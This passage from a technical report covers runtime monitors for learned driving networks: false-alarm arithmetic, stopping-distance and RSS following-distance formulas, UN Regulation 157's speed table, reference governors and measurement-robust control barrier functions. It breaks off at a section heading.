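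Engineers can also search for a monitor's blind spots. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a collision-risk monitor for Apollo that picks new simulated drives based on where its earlier predictions were wrong, and learns from them. With the same number of extra drives, this raised the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 13.2 points more than random selection or a search for traffic violations did. The method can find only the blind spots that the simulator can reproduce.

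### Unfamiliar inputs and the model's own uncertainty

A monitor can check whether the current image resembles the data the driving network was trained on. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unusual. This can reveal strange objects as well as fog. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features, so the driving network may do well on an image the autoencoder finds unfamiliar, or badly on one it finds familiar.

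The ID.3 carried an anomaly monitor based on such methods. When an actor lay down in the car's path, the monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car made an emergency stop. The team added the recorded scene to the training data. In a second run, the perception network recognised the person, the monitor raised no flag, and the car made no emergency stop. Retraining improved the perception network but also removed the alarm, so the person's safety then depended on the ordinary driving function reacting correctly, which the test did not examine.

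Unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure for at least one end-to-end driver. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it deviated from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over the next three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. By this definition, 31% of 5,119 validation frames were failures. They measured each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

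Scores that rate how unusual a scene is in the VAD planner's internal representation reached only 0.50 and 0.53. The best such score for a different network, which maps lanes, reached 0.73. VAD evidently makes many of its mistakes in ordinary scenes, so a supervisor that tightened its limits for every unusual scene would restrict VAD at the wrong times and leave it unrestricted when it failed.

The network's own uncertainty estimate should in principle be the most direct signal, and some estimates are better than the plain confidence score. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network several times on the same image, each time with some internal units randomly switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. These repeated runs take time, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use, while approximations are either still too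 slow or not reliable enough for safety. Confidence-based methods are also better at flagging unfamiliar data than at detecting mistakes. If a network has learned that overturned trucks look like part of the road, repeated runs may well give the same wrong answer every time.

### Predicting the failures of end-to-end networks

When a network outputs only a path, the supervisor has no object list to compare, so researchers have trained separate monitors to predict the network's failures from past examples. Advani and colleagues trained one on VAD's internal planning data and reached an AUROC of 0.84. Another, which used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, reached 0.90, and adding the internal data did not improve it. A supplier could therefore build a fairly strong monitor without access to the network's internals.

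That 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because the definition of failure includes the planned path. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, which are closer to what a supervisor must detect, both monitors scored only about 0.70. The monitors also seemed to predict heading errors well overall, but mainly because the network often makes these errors in turns and the monitors could recognise a turn. Within sharp bends, they did little better than chance. All of these results come from an open-loop test on recorded drives, in which the network's plans did not affect what happened next.

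In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor while three networks, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, drove the car in the CARLA simulator. The monitor calculates one risk score from each network's internal data about other road users, the car's own plan and the map. They trained it on 132 routes, tuned it on 44 and tested it on another 44. It had to predict collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route, so not all the failures came from perception.

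With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of safe frames, the monitor flagged 50% of failures for DriveTransformer, 73% for UniAD and 71% for VAD in the two seconds before they happened. A much simpler monitor that tracks only sudden changes in the plan and controls flagged 51%, 57% and 72%, respectively. The internal data clearly helped with UniAD but hardly changed the share of failures caught for the other two networks, though it gave somewhat earlier warnings. Liang and colleagues do not seem to have compared their monitor with one trained on motion and planned path, the kind that did best in the audit by Advani and colleagues, so it is still unclear whether access to the internals is worth having.

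The thresholds carried over reasonably well. On 220 new routes, with the thresholds fixed in advance, the monitor still flagged 69% to 72% of failures, with false alarms in 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames. But a false alarm in 5% of safe frames still adds up to three minutes per hour of safe driving. *EvoEye* reports longer warning times at the same target rate, with medians of 4.2 seconds in motorway scenarios and 2.8 seconds in city scenarios, but for a modular system whose components give the monitor more information.

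### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that perception is degraded 1% of the time, and that a monitor catches 95% of the degradation and raises a false alarm 2% of the time when perception is fine. In 10,000 minutes of driving, perception is degraded for 100 minutes, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 198 of the 9,900 good minutes. The share of alarms that are right is

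95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%.

About two in three of the monitor's alarms are false, even though it sounds accurate. Catching every degraded minute would raise the share of correct alarms only to 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 49%, and reaching 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The share also varies with conditions, and on a winter night when perception is degraded 10% of the time, 84% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A supervisor can therefore interpret an alarm better if it also measures the weather.

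Because only one alarm in three is correct, slowing down is a better response than stopping in a motorway lane. If the supervisor stopped the car immediately at every alarm, the car would stop needlessly 198 times in 167 hours, or more than once an hour. Many of those stops would be on fast roads, where stopping is itself dangerous. If the supervisor instead lowered the speed from 90 to 70 km/h during each alarm, and each false alarm lasted a minute, the false alarms would reduce the distance travelled by about 66 km out of 15,000, or less than half a percent.

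A graded response also gives the supervisor time to check a second monitor. If that monitor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a second alarm raises the probability that perception has degraded from 32% to 96%, which could justify a much tighter limit or a minimal risk manoeuvre. Correlated errors make agreement between the monitors weaker evidence. Both may miss the same faults, and low sun may set off both when perception is still adequate. If a fault is so severe that no lower speed is safe for long, as when the camera goes completely dark and no other sensor can replace it, the supervisor should not wait for more evidence.

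### Detection delay

A supervisor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several bad readings in a row, but the car keeps moving while it waits. With tests every 0.3 seconds, as in the Apollo experiments, requiring three consecutive failures adds 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 15 metres. If fog has cut the detection range to 60 metres and the car needs 52 to brake, it has only 8 metres to spare, so even an accurate alarm would come too late to prevent a collision with a stationary car at the edge of that range.

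A short run of perception errors can lead to a crash. In the stopped-car case that Salvi and colleagues analyse, the tracking software loses a car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At the ten frames per second in their calculation, the whole sequence takes 1.4 seconds.

Liang and colleagues' monitor gave an average warning of about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it did catch. Braking at 6 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds takes about 32 km/h off a car's speed, enough to stop it on a slow street but not on a motorway. Liang and colleagues did not test any response to the alerts. Such a monitor is better suited to triggering an emergency manoeuvre than to adjusting an envelope, because the car is already close to failure when it raises an alarm.

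Rain, dusk and a lens gradually getting dirty often give minutes of warning, although they are poor predictors of individual errors. It makes sense for the supervisor to tighten its limits early in response to these slow signals, so that the car is already travelling more slowly if its sensors start to disagree. The deer scenario also suggests that limits should tighten quickly and relax slowly, because a few seconds without an alarm may only mean that every sensor has lost track of the same obstacle.

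## How reduced perception is turned into speed and distance limits

Once the supervisor has estimated how far ahead the car can reliably detect objects, it has to convert that distance into a speed. Elementary mechanics is enough for this. Suppose a stationary object lies in the lane at the edge of the detection range R. The car first travels at its present speed v for a delay t, in which it detects the object, decides to brake and builds up brake pressure. It then brakes at a constant rate b and should stop with a margin m to spare. All of this has to fit within the range:

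v·t + v²/(2b) + m ≤ R.

The highest speed that meets this condition is

v_max = −b·t + √(b²t² + 2b(R − m)).

With a braking rate of 5 m/s², a delay of 1 second and a margin of 5 metres, a range of 100 metres permits about 94 km/h. The table also gives the permitted speed for shorter ranges, and for a longer delay or weaker brakes.

| Detection range | b = 5 m/s², t = 1 s | b = 5 m/s², t = 1.5 s | b = 2.5 m/s², t = 1 s |
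|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 94 km/h | 87 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 40 m | 52 km/h | 46 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 20 m | 30 km/h | 25 km/h | 23 km/h |

When the range drops from 100 to 40 metres, a 60% reduction, the allowed speed falls by only 45%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The delay before braking takes up a larger share of the usable distance when the range is short. At 94 km/h the car travels 26 of its 95 usable metres before it starts to brake, while at 30 km/h it travels 8 of 15.

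Heavy rain can shorten the camera's range and weaken the tyres' grip at the same time, so a supervisor that updates only R will set the limit too high. Suppose it correctly estimates a range of 40 metres and permits 52 km/h, but the wet road allows braking at only 2.5 m/s². The car will hit a stationary object first detected at 40 metres at about 32 km/h.

R also depends on the object being detected. A network may detect a lorry at 150 metres and a dark tyre on the road at 30, so the developer must decide which objects the car has to be able to stop for and use the range for the one that is hardest to detect. A bend or the crest of a hill can shorten the view further. On a narrow road with oncoming traffic, each car must be able to stop within half the distance between them, so a range of 100 metres permits about 60 km/h. The formula also omits the distance the car travels while slowing to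 its new limit.

### When the range estimate is too high

Suppose the supervisor estimates the range at 40 metres and permits 52 km/h, but the network detects a stationary car only at 20 metres. During the one-second delay the car travels 14.4 metres. It has 5.6 metres left for braking and hits the stationary car at about 44 km/h. This serious crash happens even though the supervisor detected that perception had degraded and tightened the limit.

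For any overestimate large enough to use up the margin, the impact speed is

v_impact = √(2b(R − m − d)),

where R is the range the supervisor assumed and d is the distance at which the car actually detected the object. (This holds as long as the car has started braking before it reaches the object.) The impact speed depends on the error in metres, whatever the range. A supervisor that assumes 100 metres when the true figure is 80 is only 20 metres out, which sounds like a tolerable error on a motorway, but the result is the same 44 km/h impact.

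A developer could raise the margin from 5 metres to 20. At an assumed range of 40 metres, the supervisor would then permit 36 km/h, and the car would stop just in time for the object detected at 20 metres. But whenever the range estimate was correct, the car would be unnecessarily limited to 36 km/h instead of 52.

The choice of detection distance depends on probabilities, because a network does not detect every object at the same distance. If it detects 99% of stationary cars at 40 metres or more and the rest only at 20, a limit based on 40 metres allows a 44 km/h crash in one such encounter out of a hundred. If that is too many, the developer has to base the limit on 20 metres, although the network nearly always detects the car from farther away.

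Lower speed helps a little even when the car never detects the object, because an impact at 52 km/h has about 30% of the energy of one at 94 km/h.

### Following distance

A car in traffic mostly has to avoid a moving vehicle, which will itself travel some distance while braking. The best-known formula for this case comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. If everyone follows the rules and the assumptions hold, no collisions occur. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, restate the minimum distance to the vehicle in front, which in slightly simpler notation is

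d_min = [ v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂) ]₊.

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the lead car. The response time ρ is the interval before the follower brakes, and a is the highest acceleration it might apply in that interval. The lowest rate at which the follower will brake is b₁, and the highest rate at which the lead car might brake is b₂. The plus sign outside the brackets means that a negative result counts as zero.

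The formula pessimistically assumes that the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the follower keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes only at its guaranteed rate. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 5 m/s², and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². A response time of 0.5 seconds then requires a gap of about 41 metres, and a response time of 1 second requires about 60. The follower would cover 12.5 of the extra 19 metres in the additional half second even at its initial speed. Most of the rest comes from the higher speed it may have reached before it brakes.

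Degraded perception can affect several inputs to this formula. If the software needs more camera frames to confirm that the vehicle ahead is braking, ρ increases. If the radar overestimates the lead vehicle's speed, the formula gives too short a distance. For example, if the software estimates that speed at 25 m/s when it is really 20 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 60 metres when 74 metres is required.

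The braking terms can also change. If the car from Mut and colleagues' example loses half its braking force, b₁ falls from 5 to 2.5 m/s² and the distance rises from 60 to 133 metres. Hoffmann and colleagues criticise RSS for treating such values as fixed. Their design predicts when one of the vehicle's protection mechanisms is about to limit the brakes or another actuator, and adjusts the RSS values beforehand so that the car can widen the gap gradually. The design does not cover perception faults, and they point out that the original RSS does not either.

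The formula can also give too short a distance when the following car brakes harder than the one in front, a weakness that Hoffmann and colleagues credit Sidorenko and colleagues with identifying. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 5, the formula gives about 9 metres for a one-second response time. That leaves enough room between the cars' stopping points, but the follower closes nearly 12 metres on the lead vehicle before their speeds match, so they collide before stopping. A developer who lengthens the gap for poor perception should therefore check it throughout the braking manoeuvre as well as at the end.

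### Bringing uncertainty into the rules

RSS assumes that the speeds and positions it receives are correct. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, acknowledges that errors in position or object recognition can make the safety conditions wrong, and names neural networks as a big source of such errors. *PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, proposed a version of RSS that accounts for perceptual uncertainty. The method is easiest to follow in Czarnecki's talk, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*.

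PURSS starts by separating harmful perception errors from harmless ones. Safe(s) is the set of actions that the RSS rules allow in situation s. If the true situation is s and the car perceives s′, the error creates a risk only if Safe(s′) contains an action that is not in Safe(s). Mistaking a standing pedestrian for one moving at 0.1 m/s may create no risk, because the car should do the same in both cases. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how testers can apply the same criterion before a car goes on the road, by comparing the actions the rules would allow based on the tested system's perception with those they would allow based on a reference system's.

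While driving, the car doesn't know s. PURSS therefore has the perception system report a set of situations, S, that it considers credible. A single speed becomes an interval, and "car" may become the broader class "vehicle". The planner may choose only an action that is safe in every one of them:

Safe(S) = ⋂ Safe(s), taken over all s in S.

Suppose the car measures a gap of 60 metres and a lead speed of 25 m/s, and needs one second to respond, as before. If both measurements are exact, the gap is just sufficient. If they could be wrong by 3 metres and 1 m/s, the true gap could be as small as 57 metres and the lead speed as low as 24 m/s. At that lead speed the car needs a gap of 63 metres, so it should drop back until it measures about 66, which leaves room for the 3-metre error. In thicker fog the errors might grow to 10 metres and 3 m/s, and the measured gap would have to be about 79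 metres. The envelope therefore tightens without a separate rule for fog, provided the perception system estimates its own errors accurately.

The width of the intervals depends on a level α, in effect the tolerated chance that the true situation lies outside the set. Czarnecki varies the level with the question. Determining whether anything obstructs the lane requires a level of 10⁻⁹ all of the time within the ODD, and a distance accurate to 5 centimetres. Determining whether the obstruction is a stationary object or a vehicle that the car could follow requires only 10⁻⁴, for 90% of the time. During the other 10%, the car presumably has to choose an action that is safe in either case, which would normally mean preparing to stop.

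These levels are very hard to demonstrate by testing. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent cases without an error. For one in a billion, it needs about three billion. Czarnecki concluded that developers could not assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, but that they could use it to reduce risk further ahead, where there is time to correct mistakes. Detectors have improved since his talk, which predates 2020, but the rate of missed detections that Salvi and colleagues calculated for single frames is still far higher than these levels allow.

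*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) sets a risk threshold, which limits the probability that the envelope the car applies is smaller than the one it would need if it could observe everything. The threshold lets a developer state openly how much risk remains. The calculated probability is only as accurate as the error model behind it, and a model fitted to clear-weather data will probably make the envelope too small in fog.

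### Objects that the car never detects

If the perception system reports an empty road with high confidence, every situation in S is an empty road, and the intersection rules nothing out. PURSS shares this weakness with Törngren and colleagues' risk estimate. The review of perception testing notes a related gap in earlier work by Salay and colleagues, which graded perception errors by the worst harm they could lead to. That work covered uncertainty about an object's class but left uncertainty about whether the object exists to future work.

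Czarnecki's scheme partly remedies this by treating "no obstruction" as a classification that itself needs support at the 10⁻⁹ level. A car that can't confirm that the lane is free has to allow for an obstruction, which in practice means slowing down. This should work well in dense fog or with a dirty lens, because the evidence for a free lane weakens along with the other evidence. It fails when the network is wrongly certain, as with the overturned lorry. Only an independent sensor or a standing speed limit helps in that case, because R, ρ and the width of the intervals all depend on information that the car does not have.

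### Boundaries found by simulation

The formulas describe how the car brakes, but they don't include how its planner reacts to a wrong object list. A false obstacle might make one planner brake gently and another swerve. A developer can run many simulations to find where perception errors begin to cause violations, instead of calculating a limit.

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding that boundary, called MLCSHE ("ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope"), and applies it to Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The search replaces the output of Pylot's obstacle detector with up to two invented pedestrians or vehicles that appear and move across the camera image. It also varies the road, the weather, the time of day and the number of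 pedestrians. A run counts as unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

The search has to choose 29 values for each simulation, too many to try every combination. MLCSHE splits the problem by maintaining one population of driving scenarios and another of detector outputs. It pairs members of the two, simulates each pair, and breeds new candidates from the ones closest to the hazard boundary. Because CARLA moves its pedestrians at random and small changes in input can have large effects, Sharifi and colleagues define the boundary by probability rather than as a sharp line. They estimate what share of the simulations most similar to a given pair were unsafe, and place the boundary where that share is 10%.

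They compared the method with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves scenario and detector output together. Each method was run ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run. The table shows the average number of clearly different boundary points each method found. The first column shows how close to 10% the unsafe share had to be, including the uncertainty of the estimate.

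| Unsafe share within | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 percentage points | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 4.5 percentage points | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 9 percentage points | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 18 percentage points | 315.4 | 94.1 | 19.0 |

MLCSHE was clearly better at finding many different points near the boundary, but only when "near" was defined loosely. With a tolerance of 9 percentage points, a region where almost one in five simulations is unsafe still counts as lying on the 10% boundary. At the strictest tolerance at which any method found boundary points, the genetic algorithm did better. Sharifi and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of simulations, and MLCSHE was still finding new points when it reached that limit. Each simulation took about five minutes, and the whole comparison took more than 1,800 hours.

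A stopping formula applies to any car whose range, delay and brakes are known, and an engineer can see why a limit changed. A boundary found by simulation includes the planner's odd reactions, but it applies to only one driving system and doesn't explain why a limit changed. Because the search uses synthetic detector outputs, the developer could retrain or replace the detector without repeating the search, but a new planner would probably require a new one. A few hundred test points also cover a 29-dimensional space very thinly, so a supervisor would often have to judge situations that are not close to any tested one.

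The experiment counted boundary points, but no supervisor used them to restrict a car. A later thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024), presents a runtime monitor, but this is a separate contribution that uses a neural network to predict safety violations from recent measurements. For now, the map seems most useful during development, for instance to find combinations of weather and traffic in which the calculated speed limit is too high.

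### The speed table in UN Regulation 157

Regulators already link speed to perception in law. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, where the system drives and a human takes over on request. The details below come from its 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, has since amended that text. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks such rules, lists a supplement adopted in June 2025 that mainly concerns lane changes, and a Council of the EU document lists Regulation 157 among many up for modification in June 2026.

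The regulation distinguishes two speed limits, much as this report distinguishes the ODD from the operational envelope. The manufacturer declares the "specified maximum speed" for optimum conditions, and the system selects the "maximum operational speed" for the current environment and state of its sensors. At any speed up to the maximum operational speed, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane.

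The regulation gives a table of minimum forward detection ranges by declared speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². The last column shows the range the stopping formula would require with a 1-second delay and a 5-metre margin.

| Declared maximum speed | Minimum range in Regulation 157 | Range from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 49 m |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 62 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 77 m |
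| 90 km/h | 75 m | 93 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 110 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 129 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 149 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 172 m |

From 70 km/h upwards, the regulation's distances cover braking and a delay of about half a second, with no margin. A computer that detects the object at once can react in that time, but one that needs several more frames to confirm the detection cannot. Eichenseer and colleagues' camera-only car, with its 135-metre range at night, could drive at about 122 km/h by the table, which allows interpolation, and at 113 km/h by the formula.

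A lookup table like this is easy to use and to check. The supervisor needs no model of the car, and an inspector can verify eight numbers. Its weakness is that the braking rate and the delay are fixed inside those numbers, so they can't be adjusted for a wet road. Because a car can't always achieve the range and braking rate in the table, the regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to the actual detection range and braking capability. The manufacturer must demonstrate its strategy for this to the technical service, the body that tests vehicles for approval. In effect, the table applies to the design, and the system needs something like the stopping formula to limit its speed while driving, although the regulation doesn't prescribe a particular calculation.

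Availability also depends on detection range. The system must detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce the range. The regulation's acceptable responses include refusing to switch on, returning control to the driver, and slowing down when visibility is too low. The system must also check its own performance continuously. One suggested check is to confirm that it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the car started. This is sensible because it requires positive evidence of good perception, not just the absence of error messages. But it would miss a degradation that begins an hour later unless the system keeps repeating the check.

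The rules for following distance take less account of perception. Up to 60 km/h, they set a minimum time gap that rises with speed, from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h for cars and vans. The gap at 60 km/h is 26.7 metres, which corresponds in the RSS formula to a response time of about 0.67 seconds with the braking rates used above. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply. The minimum gap does not change when perception degrades, so a manufacturer that wants a longer gap in fog has to add it.

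The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime, but gives no probability for "reliably". The technical service checks the declared distance in track tests, which can reveal a range that is generally too short but are unlikely to reveal a miss that happens once in 10,000 encounters. Under another clause, a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not" lead to a hazardous event. This clause comes closest to covering a learned model's confident mistakes, but its wording is weaker than the "shall" used nearly everywhere else in the regulation. The manufacturer must still describe its design strategies and show that they are safe.

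### Rules for cars without a driver

DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), guidance from France's transport directorate, gives each degraded version of a driving system its own formal limits, or ODD. It warns that developers tend to assume the car will recognise objects without ambiguity, and that this assumption fails when a component breaks or when fog, rain or changing light affects visibility. It also requires the system to measure the conditions in its ODD or get them from equipment outside the vehicle. A rule such as "no more than 50 km/h when visibility is below 60 metres" is therefore useful only if the car can measure visibility or receive that measurement. The guidance adds that manufacturers may be reluctant to publish a precise list of what a car can detect, because it would reveal the car's capabilities to competitors.

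The new UN regulation on automated driving systems is meant for vehicles that handle the whole driving task. It covers passenger vehicles (including buses), goods vehicles, and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). WP.29 adopted it in June 2026 and numbered it 185, but it is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still describes it as a draft and starts a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect the same day, at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month. Countries that object, or give notice that they will not apply it yet, will not be bound from that date.

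UN News reports that its central requirement is for automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the design is robust and complies with traffic rules, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

A comparison with a competent driver is a different kind of standard from a table of ranges. A competent driver slows down in fog, so a car that continues at 90 km/h with 40 metres of range would clearly fail. But the comparison does not specify a speed for a given range. A manufacturer would have to derive that relation for its own sensors and brakes, and then defend its values for R, t and b with test results.

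## How limits are imposed on a learned driver, and what happens during the change

When fog cuts a car's detection range from 100 to 40 metres, the stopping formula lowers the permitted speed from 94 to 52 km/h, but the learned driving function may still plan to drive at 94 km/h. The supervisor can impose the new limit at five places between the network's input and the wheels, and each requires a different kind of access to the driving function.

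| Where the limit acts | What the supervisor must read or change | Does an end-to-end network permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | A target speed, route command or instruction | Only if developers trained it with such an input |
| Constraint inside the planner | The planner's optimisation, or the steps in which a network forms its path | Only with access to the internals |
| Selection among candidates | Several planned paths with their speeds | Yes, if the network outputs several paths |
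| Cap on the final command | Speed, steering and pedal commands, and the car's own motion | Yes |
| Ban on manoeuvres or roads | The route, the map and the intended manoeuvre | Roads yes, if it follows a route; manoeuvres only if the planned path reveals them |

Supplying the limit as a new input leaves the network the most freedom. If the network responds to the limit, it can plan around it, for instance by staying behind a coach instead of starting a slow overtake. But an input cannot force the network to comply. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that LMDrive, a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, still has difficulty with ambiguous and unseen ones. Penalising violations during training doesn't ensure compliance either. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) used such penalties to keep a racing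 car stable, but reports that they cannot guarantee that the car respects its limits at every time step.

A conventional planner solves an optimisation problem, so the supervisor can add "no faster than 52 km/h" as a condition that every solution must meet. A generative network forms a path in several steps, and software can push each step towards safer paths. In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) combined this kind of guidance with safety constraints during training. The combination reduced catastrophic planning failures by 48% compared with an earlier planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. Failures still occurred, so this guidance makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

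Selection happens after the network has produced its candidate paths. The planner in *DriveAnchor* (2026), which runs on thousands of vehicles, passes six candidates to a rule-based selector that chooses one. A supervisor could make such a selector reject every path above 52 km/h, but a network planning for 94 km/h may produce six paths that are all too fast. The selector would therefore also need a slow candidate from another source. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead calculates a new path that satisfies the constraints and stays close to the planner's whole set of options. Staying close to the whole set matters when the planner switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, because a filter that corrects only the preferred path ignores the alternative.

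A cap on the final command works with almost any network, since every driving system produces commands, but it comes too late to change the plan behind them. The supervisor can ban motorways by removing them from the route before the car joins one, but a car already on a motorway has to reach an exit. To ban overtaking, the supervisor must detect a lane change in the planned path. If the network outputs only a steering angle, the supervisor may not detect the lane change until the car has started to move over.

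### Reference governors

A reference governor adjusts what the planner requests before the request reaches the controller that carries it out. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022) describes it as an add-on, so engineers can leave a well-designed controller unchanged. At each step n the planner requests a value r, such as a speed, and the governor passes on

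vₙ = vₙ₋₁ + κ(rₙ − vₙ₋₁).

*Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) uses this formula, where vₙ₋₁ is the last value the governor passed on and κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the car within its limits. The governor checks this by predicting what would happen if the car held the new value from then on (*Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments*, 2026). If the car is holding 80 km/h, the planner requests 100, and the largest safe κ is 0.4, the governor passes on 88. If nothing above 80 is safe, κ is zero and the car stays at 80.

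The governor's guarantee depends on being able to keep the last value, and a sudden perception fault can make that impossible. When the limit drops from 94 to 52 km/h, the last value is too high, and if the planner's request stays at 94, no κ gives an acceptable result. The supervisor therefore has to provide a separate plan for slowing down, and the guarantee applies again only once the car is back within its limits.

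Engineers have mostly used governors to enforce vehicles' mechanical limits. *Reference Governor Strategies for Vehicle Rollover Avoidance* (2016) limits steering commands to keep a vehicle from tipping over. *Safe Learning Reference Governor* (2021) applies the same approach to a simulated fuel truck, whose sloshing load is hard to model, and gradually learns how much the truck can safely steer. In a related simulation, the Automotive Research Center's *Learn Your Limits* used a learning governor to protect an autonomous steering algorithm. Adding a precomputed safe set shortened the learning time by 25%. A truck can measure how far its load shifted after each bend, but a car can't learn its perception limits in the same way because it gets no such measurement for a pedestrian it failed to detect.

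### Control barrier functions and perception error

A control barrier function, h, expresses how much safety margin the car has left. It is positive while the car is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The car may use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once h reaches zero. Among the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one nearest to the planner's.

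For a car travelling at 52 km/h towards a stationary object, h can be defined as the distance to the object minus the 40 metres the car needs to stop. With γ = 0.5 per second, the filter allows acceleration of up to 1.4 m/s² at 80 metres from the object. It requires braking of at least 1.2 m/s² at 60 metres and 3.7 m/s² at 40 metres.

The calculation assumes that the car knows the distance. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, drop that assumption and suppose only that the error in the car's estimate of its situation never exceeds a known bound ε. In simplified notation, their condition is

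dh/dt − ε(A + B|u|) ≥ −γh,

where u is the command and the filter calculates h and dh/dt from the estimate. A and B are constants that express how much an error in the estimate could change the other terms. If only the distance is uncertain, B is zero and A equals γ, so an error bound of 10 metres has the same effect as moving the object 10 metres closer. At an estimated 60 metres, the required braking rises from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s². If B is above zero, strong commands need extra margin because their effect is uncertain too.

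Dean and colleagues tested the robust filter on a simulated Segway, using a learned model to estimate its position and tilt from camera images. With an assumed error bound of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway within its tilt limits, but an ordinary filter did not. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues then drove a real Segway at 1 m/s towards a line it was not supposed to cross, with an error bound of 0.4 metres. Under the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line even though its estimated position stayed behind it. The robust filter kept both the Segway and its estimated position behind the line.

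If the true error exceeds ε, the proof no longer applies. A filter that allows for 10 metres of error may calculate a comfortable margin when the true error is 20 metres and no margin remains. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research usually analyses average error, whereas their proof needs a bound that holds for every input. The method also assumes that the sensor data determine the true situation uniquely. That assumption fails when a pedestrian is missing entirely from the object list, and no reasonable value of ε covers the error.

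Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, show how badly a filter can fail on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from lidar data for a simulated model racing car. An ordinary barrier filter prevented every collision with round obstacles, but the car collided in 18% of 1,000 runs with larger squares, triangles and stars. They also deliberately steered a simulated four-legged robot towards obstacles. With the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 2% of runs in the high-contrast scenes its network had been trained on. It collided in 97% of runs when the light was washed out to imitate dense fog and a cube replaced the sphere.

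Yun and Azizan's own filter enlarges ε when the network's uncertainty rises, and it had no collisions in either test with unfamiliar inputs. The racing car got stuck in 66% of runs when they measured uncertainty with an ensemble of networks, and in 4% when they used a method that needs less computation. But the second method's error interval contained the true distance only 21% of the time. Its lack of collisions is a good experimental result that the theory does not explain. The ordinary filter also made no allowance for error, so the comparison doesn't show how Dean's filter with a fixed bound would have performed.

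In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) describe a way to build a robust filter without knowing the size of the error beforehand. The designer therefore does not have to guess that size, although no filter could compensate for an unlimited error.

### When a correction becomes an override

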